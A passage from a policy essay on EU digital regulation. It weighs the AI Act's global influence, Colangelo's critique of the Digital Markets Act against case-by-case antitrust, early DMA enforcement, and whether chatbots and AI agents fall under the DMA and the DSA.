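Foreign legislators have borrowed parts of the Act more often than the whole. American lawyers say it influenced Colorado's AI law, which the state postponed in 2025 before it took effect. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that takes its framework from the Act and strengthens protection of fundamental rights. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* gives Chile as another example of a country emulating the Act.

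South Korea's law has a category of "high-impact" AI that resembles the EU's high-risk tier, but its maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000. Japan's 2025 law contains no penalties. China has largely taken its own approach, and the US federal government treats EU digital rules as unfair to American companies. This pattern fits Crum's prediction better than Bradford's theory.

The evidence on companies is more favourable to the EU, but limited. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a June 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation sample of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mention the AI Act in their public disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU, most often in the United States. But the Act applies to any company that sells AI systems in the EU, wherever it is based, so an American firm may mention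 it because it has European customers. The disclosures don't establish that such firms give customers outside the EU the same protections, which a de facto Brussels effect would require.

General-purpose models offer a better test of influence abroad, because they are hard to split into separate versions for different markets. In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice for developers of these models, while Meta refused. When a signatory tests a model for dangerous abilities before its European release, it is testing the same model it sells everywhere. However, these companies already ran such tests before the Act applied to them, so the code may have standardised their practice more than it changed it.

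Companies have also withheld products, as the EPICENTER introduction claims. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, in the EU, citing the unpredictable regulatory environment. Meta's main dispute at the time was with data protection authorities over training on users' posts, so the decision is poor evidence against the AI Act in particular. But it does suggest that the European market isn't always attractive enough to satisfy Bradford's first condition.

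The EU's own postponement of the high-risk rules is relevant to her second condition, regulatory capacity. The Commission justified the delay by citing unfinished technical standards and member states that had been slow to appoint authorities. A foreign legislature deciding whether to copy the rules therefore can't yet learn from Europe's experience of applying them. South Korea's law took effect in January 2026, so the first lessons about regulating this kind of AI may come from there.

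## Enforcement and market record: competition law and the Digital Markets Act

Colangelo makes his fullest case against ex ante rules in his chapter on the DMA for Stagnaro and Năsulea. He starts from the principle that economic regulation needs a market failure to justify it. He argues that lawmakers instead wrote the DMA because they believed antitrust enforcement had failed against the largest platforms and wanted a faster way to achieve the same goals.

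### A shortcut around antitrust

In an ordinary abuse case, a competition authority must define a market, show that the company dominates it and that its conduct harms competition, and consider any benefits. The DMA removes all these requirements for gatekeepers. Colangelo calls it a shortcut because its duties restate cases that European authorities had already brought. For example, the ban on gatekeepers ranking their own services above competitors' follows *Google Shopping*, in which the Commission fined Google for favouring its own price comparison service in search results.

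Supporters of the DMA say that competition cases against digital platforms take too long. Colangelo replies that they rely on *Google Shopping* alone, where the Commission investigated for about seven years before its 2017 decision and the Court of Justice gave the final judgment in 2024. He considers the case an outlier, since such proceedings take about two years on average across the EU. He thinks authorities need that time because the same conduct can hurt one group of a platform's users and help another. The DMA saves the time by dropping the investigation, an approach he finds close to "summary justice".

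The two-year average is less reassuring if it leaves out appeals, which took another seven years in *Google Shopping*. The DMA's defenders can also use the overlap with earlier cases to argue that, if authorities have repeatedly found the same harm, a general rule spares them from proving it again against the next company. But that argument holds only where the earlier cases established harm. The Commission's case on Amazon's use of sellers' data ended in 2022 with promises from the company and no finding that it had broken the law, yet the DMA bans the practice.

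### Android Auto

Colangelo concedes that antitrust has a weakness in its remedies and illustrates it with a dispute between Google and Enel, an Italian electricity company. Enel's app JuicePass let drivers find, book and pay for charging points. Enel wanted it to work with Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's screen, but Google refused. Italy's competition authority suspected that Google was protecting Google Maps. In 2021 it fined Google and ordered it to develop a template that all makers of such apps could use.

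Google appealed, and the Italian court asked the Court of Justice whether a dominant company must build something that doesn't yet exist, and for whom. Colangelo thought these questions showed the limits of antitrust. A competition authority can order access, but someone then has to settle the technical details and the price, and a regulator has more practice at that.

The Court ruled in February 2025, after Colangelo had written the chapter. It held that Google's refusal could be an abuse even if Enel could do business without Android Auto, because Google had built the platform for outside developers as well as for itself. This test is much easier to meet than the one in *Magill*, where the listings had to be indispensable. The Court also held that the lack of a template does not in itself justify a refusal. Google must develop one within a reasonable time unless doing so is technically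 impossible or would endanger the platform's security or integrity, and it may charge an appropriate fee.

The ruling supports Colangelo's view that competition law can adapt to digital markets, but it gives less support to his argument about speed. The Italian authority took about two years to reach its decision, in line with his average, but the Court ruled almost four years later and left others to work out the reasonable time and the fee.

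Colangelo doubts that the DMA will do better because, he says, the Commission cannot determine exactly what compliance should look like. That claim is too strong, since Article 8 of the DMA lets the Commission specify the measures a gatekeeper must take to meet many of its duties, including interoperability (the ability of different products to work together). The Commission used this power against Apple in March 2025, a month after the chapter appeared.

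### The DMA's first years

The Commission has opened seven proceedings against gatekeepers for breaking the DMA, according to IAI, an Italian institute for international affairs. Two led to fines in April 2025. The Commission fined Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from steering customers to offers outside its App Store, and Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying and letting it combine their data for advertising. Both cases took about thirteen months from opening to decision, less than the average Colangelo gives.

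The Commission was even faster with Google's search data. It opened proceedings in January 2026 to specify what Google must share with competing search engines and issued a binding decision in July, according to Search Engine Journal. But the duty to share had applied since March 2024, so competitors waited more than two years for the details. Colangelo had correctly predicted that the rules would not be self-enforcing.

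Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, gives the best reply in defence of the DMA. An AI assistant on an Android phone needs a gesture that opens it, access to what is on the screen and permission to act inside other apps. Google reserves these features for its own assistant, Gemini. Assistants improve with use, so an early advantage may grow until competitors can no longer catch up. If so, even a two-year investigation could end too late, while the DMA allows the Commission to open Android before that happens. The argument depends on how quickly assistants improve with use, which is hard to measure in advance.

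There is still little evidence that the DMA changes markets. According to ProMarket, Louis Pape and Michelangelo Rossi found that its ban on self-preferencing had little effect on the popularity of Google Maps, apparently because users prefer it. Discussion at a European University Institute debate was more positive about interoperability, where the institute reports early signs of an effect. These findings are compatible, since a company that wants to build a rival assistant may need access to Android even if most people keep using Google Maps.

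Access also creates security risks. In its response to the Commission's review of the DMA, ICLE describes requests for access to the part of Apple's iOS that compiles code while a program is running. Security specialists consider this a serious vulnerability because an attacker could use the same access to run harmful code.

### AI assistants and the list of core platform services

The DMA applies to ten types of core platform service, including search engines, browsers, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing. The list does not include language models or chatbots. The Commission can therefore regulate Gemini where Google builds it into Android or Search, but an equally popular chatbot from a company with no listed service may fall outside the DMA.

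Colangelo discusses this gap in *The DMA's AI Dilemma*, an April 2026 article for the blog Truth on the Market. He argues that competition law is slow but adapts, whereas sector-specific rules work quickly but lock in assumptions about the market that new technology can overturn. ICLE's white paper on the DMA and AI agents develops the same argument. It names no author, but its wording is so close to the article's that Colangelo may have written it.

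AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, are especially hard to classify. A hotel listed on a booking site has signed up with the site, but if an agent books a room through the hotel's own website, the hotel may not know that the agent exists. The agent still decides which hotels the user considers, but it isn't obviously a service that connects businesses with customers. Göhsl (2025), in *Future proofing the DMA for Agentic AI*, finds it far from certain that the DMA applies to agents, because their business models differ from those of platforms.

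Bostoen and Jan Krämer (2025) are more optimistic in *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI*. The DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that processes requests and, based on them, provides access to other services or controls devices. A chatbot through which people shop seems to fit that definition, while one that only answers questions probably doesn't. According to the University of Passau, where Krämer works, the study's central finding is that the DMA is "surprisingly future-proof". Bostoen and Krämer still recommend changing the legislation in the longer term, because a company should be able to tell from the text whether the law applies to it.

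ChatGPT may also come under the DMA as a search engine. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated it a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online content and the risks of large platforms. It was the first chatbot to receive such a designation (The Straits Times, *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules*, 2026). About 159 million people in the EU use its search function each month. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the DMA also covers search engines, so they no longer consider it far-fetched that OpenAI could become a gatekeeper.

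The DMA presumes that a company is a gatekeeper only if, among other things, its service has had at least 45 million monthly users in the EU in each of the last three financial years. OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT in late 2024, so to designate it as a gatekeeper, the Commission would probably have to wait or build its case on other evidence. Colangelo also discusses the DSA designation in "One AI, Two Rulebooks", which opens with the observation that ChatGPT drafts memos and plans trips as well as searching the web.

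### New entrants, cloud and chips

ICLE's white paper questions whether AI needs platform-style regulation at all, because newcomers have done so well. If Google, Meta and the other gatekeepers could have extended their power into AI, the rise of OpenAI and Anthropic would have been far less likely. Investors have also been willing to finance challengers such as OpenAI, which raised $122 billion in early 2026. And network effects are weaker for language models than for platforms. People join a messaging app because their friends use it, but they gain little directly when other people use the same language model.

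The success of the newcomers is good evidence against the fear that incumbents' data would determine which companies succeed. The investment is more ambiguous. The white paper cites a report that Google planned to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, and an announcement about computing capacity that Anthropic gets through Google. A challenger that relies on a competitor for money and computing power still competes, but it may not be fully independent.

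The white paper accepts that a few providers control most of the cloud services on which developers train and run their models. This is hard to reconcile with ICLE's response to the DMA review, which describes competition and new entry as typical of every level of AI production. Developers also need specialised chips, which the DMA doesn't cover.

The DMA has listed cloud computing from the start, but its criteria suit consumer platforms better than companies that rent out computing power. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Gatekeepers in the Cloud* explores ways to designate cloud providers anyway and argues for "cloud neutrality". In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the DMA. Bostoen and Krämer suggest a narrower change, in which the duty to grant access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms would also cover cloud services.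 This would help an AI developer whose cloud supplier sells a competing model.

ICLE's proposals are less specific. The white paper calls for a distinct competition policy for AI without saying what it would contain. It also concedes that the DMA's logic of acting before market positions harden supports extending the law to new AI companies. ICLE's review response is clearer. It opposes adding AI to the DMA's list of services and wants authorities to apply competition law case by case, asking who the customers are, what the product is and what could replace it. For example, a tool for reading X-rays doesn't compete with a model that predicts how proteins fold. This is a good reason not to list "AI" as a single service, but a weaker one against listing general-purpose assistants. ICLE opposes that narrower option on the grounds that the market is too young and that fixed rules would discourage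 developers from trying new designs.

### The Commission's 2026 review

In a joint paper published by the European Commission (2025) before it finished its review, the high-level group of digital regulators asked for more clarity on how far the DMA currently covers AI services. The group observed that gatekeepers have a strong presence at several levels of AI production.

The Commission concluded in spring 2026 that the DMA is fit for purpose and needs no amendment. Its review focuses on how existing gatekeepers use AI in services the law already covers. In the accompanying staff document, the Commission accepts that the DMA cannot solve every competition problem in AI and that antitrust must deal with new kinds of conduct. Wolters Kluwer's *All that Glitters is not a DMA Review* agrees that the law has made markets fairer in some cases, but doubts the Commission's broader claim of success.

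In his April article, Colangelo calls the Commission "both right and wrong". Its decision to leave the list unchanged looks more defensible since the ChatGPT designation, which showed that an existing legal category can cover a new product. But that designation was possible because ChatGPT searches the web, so it is little evidence that an existing category would cover an agent that only books, buys or negotiates.

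### How the AI Act affects competition

The AI Act regulates dangerous uses and models regardless of a company's market position, but it still affects competition. The fixed costs of compliance for high-risk products favour companies with many customers. The computing threshold for general-purpose models partly offsets this, because the heaviest duties fall on developers of the largest models, who can usually afford them.

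The Act requires model developers to give information to the firms that build on their models, which may help smaller companies. The maker of a hiring tool, for example, can use it to compare suppliers and so depend less on any one of them. But the Act does not give that firm a right to be supplied or to pay a fair price. A large company that makes both the model and a competing hiring tool already has the information, and may have little reason to help a smaller rival.

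Smaller firms can also adapt an existing model without taking on all the original developer's duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Even then, its duties are limited to the modification. Without such a rule, the Act would have discouraged small companies from customising large models.

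The Act also gives competition authorities a new source of evidence. National authorities that check AI products must report each year any findings that could matter for competition law. For example, an inspector examining software that scores loan applicants might discover that most banks in a country use the same supplier, which pools their data. The banks may then be setting terms in parallel without communicating with each other. Without the inspector's report, a competition authority might never learn how the software works.

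Overlapping laws, however, can favor large companies. OpenAI already has duties under the AI Act for its models. From January 2027, it must also assess the risks of ChatGPT under the DSA, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. A recital of the AI Act limits the duplication by presuming that a company has met the Act's risk duties for a model if its DSA assessment covers the same risks. But Vermeulen and Lemoine consider it unsettled how far the DSA duties extend beyond search to ordinary chat, so OpenAI cannot be sure how far its DSA assessment will count toward its AI Act duties. A large company can pay lawyers to sort this out more easily than a new competitor can, although the DSA's strictest duties apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users.

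Colangelo finds a similar overlap between the DMA and antitrust. Several member states have given their competition authorities new powers over digital platforms, so a company could face proceedings from both the European Commission and a national authority for the same conduct. He calls this a clear violation of the rule against punishing someone twice for the same offence. Since 2022, however, the Court of Justice has allowed parallel proceedings if the two laws pursue different aims, the authorities coordinate and the total penalty is proportionate. Even when they are lawful, parallel proceedings create costs and uncertainty for companies.

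### From platform rules to the AI Act

Colangelo has not applied his criticism of the DMA to the AI Act in any known text. Some of it would readily apply, especially his warning that detailed rules quickly become outdated. The Commission's draft of the AI Act predated ChatGPT, and legislators had to add the chapter on general-purpose models later. But the AI Act is easier to update than the DMA, because the Commission can add high-risk uses within the areas Annex III already lists, while adding a new type of core platform service to the DMA requires legislation.

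Colangelo's point about market failure supports the Act. A job applicant doesn't choose the software that ranks her and cannot see its mistakes, and its maker loses nothing when an employer wrongly rejects her. Economists would call this an externality, a harm to someone outside the transaction. Competition between software makers won't remove it, because they compete to sell to employers. By his standard, this is a better reason for regulation than dissatisfaction with antitrust enforcement.

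Colangelo also argues that the DMA duplicates competition law, which he says already works. No existing law is as complete a substitute for the AI Act. Discrimination law protects job applicants but leaves them to find the evidence. The EU's revised product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, will allow courts to presume that complex software was defective when this is excessively difficult to prove. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not the loss of a job. In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate law on AI liability. The logs that the AI Act requires could make ex post claims easier, so here ex ante rules and ex post enforcement support each other.

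Colangelo's concern about absolute rules applies to only part of the AI Act. A DMA prohibition can block conduct that would have benefited consumers, and the company cannot defend itself by proving the benefit. The AI Act's outright bans carry the same risk. But a company may sell a high-risk system once it has tested and documented it, so an unnecessary requirement usually adds expense and delay without keeping the product off the market, except perhaps when a small firm lacks the capital to comply.

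The two laws differ most in whether the harm they address can be repaired afterwards. If an antitrust decision comes late, the injured competitor can still claim damages and an authority can order the dominant company to grant access, although customers may not return. No such remedy can help a patient killed by a faulty surgical robot. If someone used a model to help release a dangerous pathogen, the damage could exceed what its developer could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit would be a weak deterrent. Ex ante testing makes most sense for these cases. Much of the high-risk list concerns harm that is easier to correct, such as a wrong exam mark or a refused loan. Colangelo's preference for judging conduct case by case is more plausible there, provided the people affected can find out what the software did.
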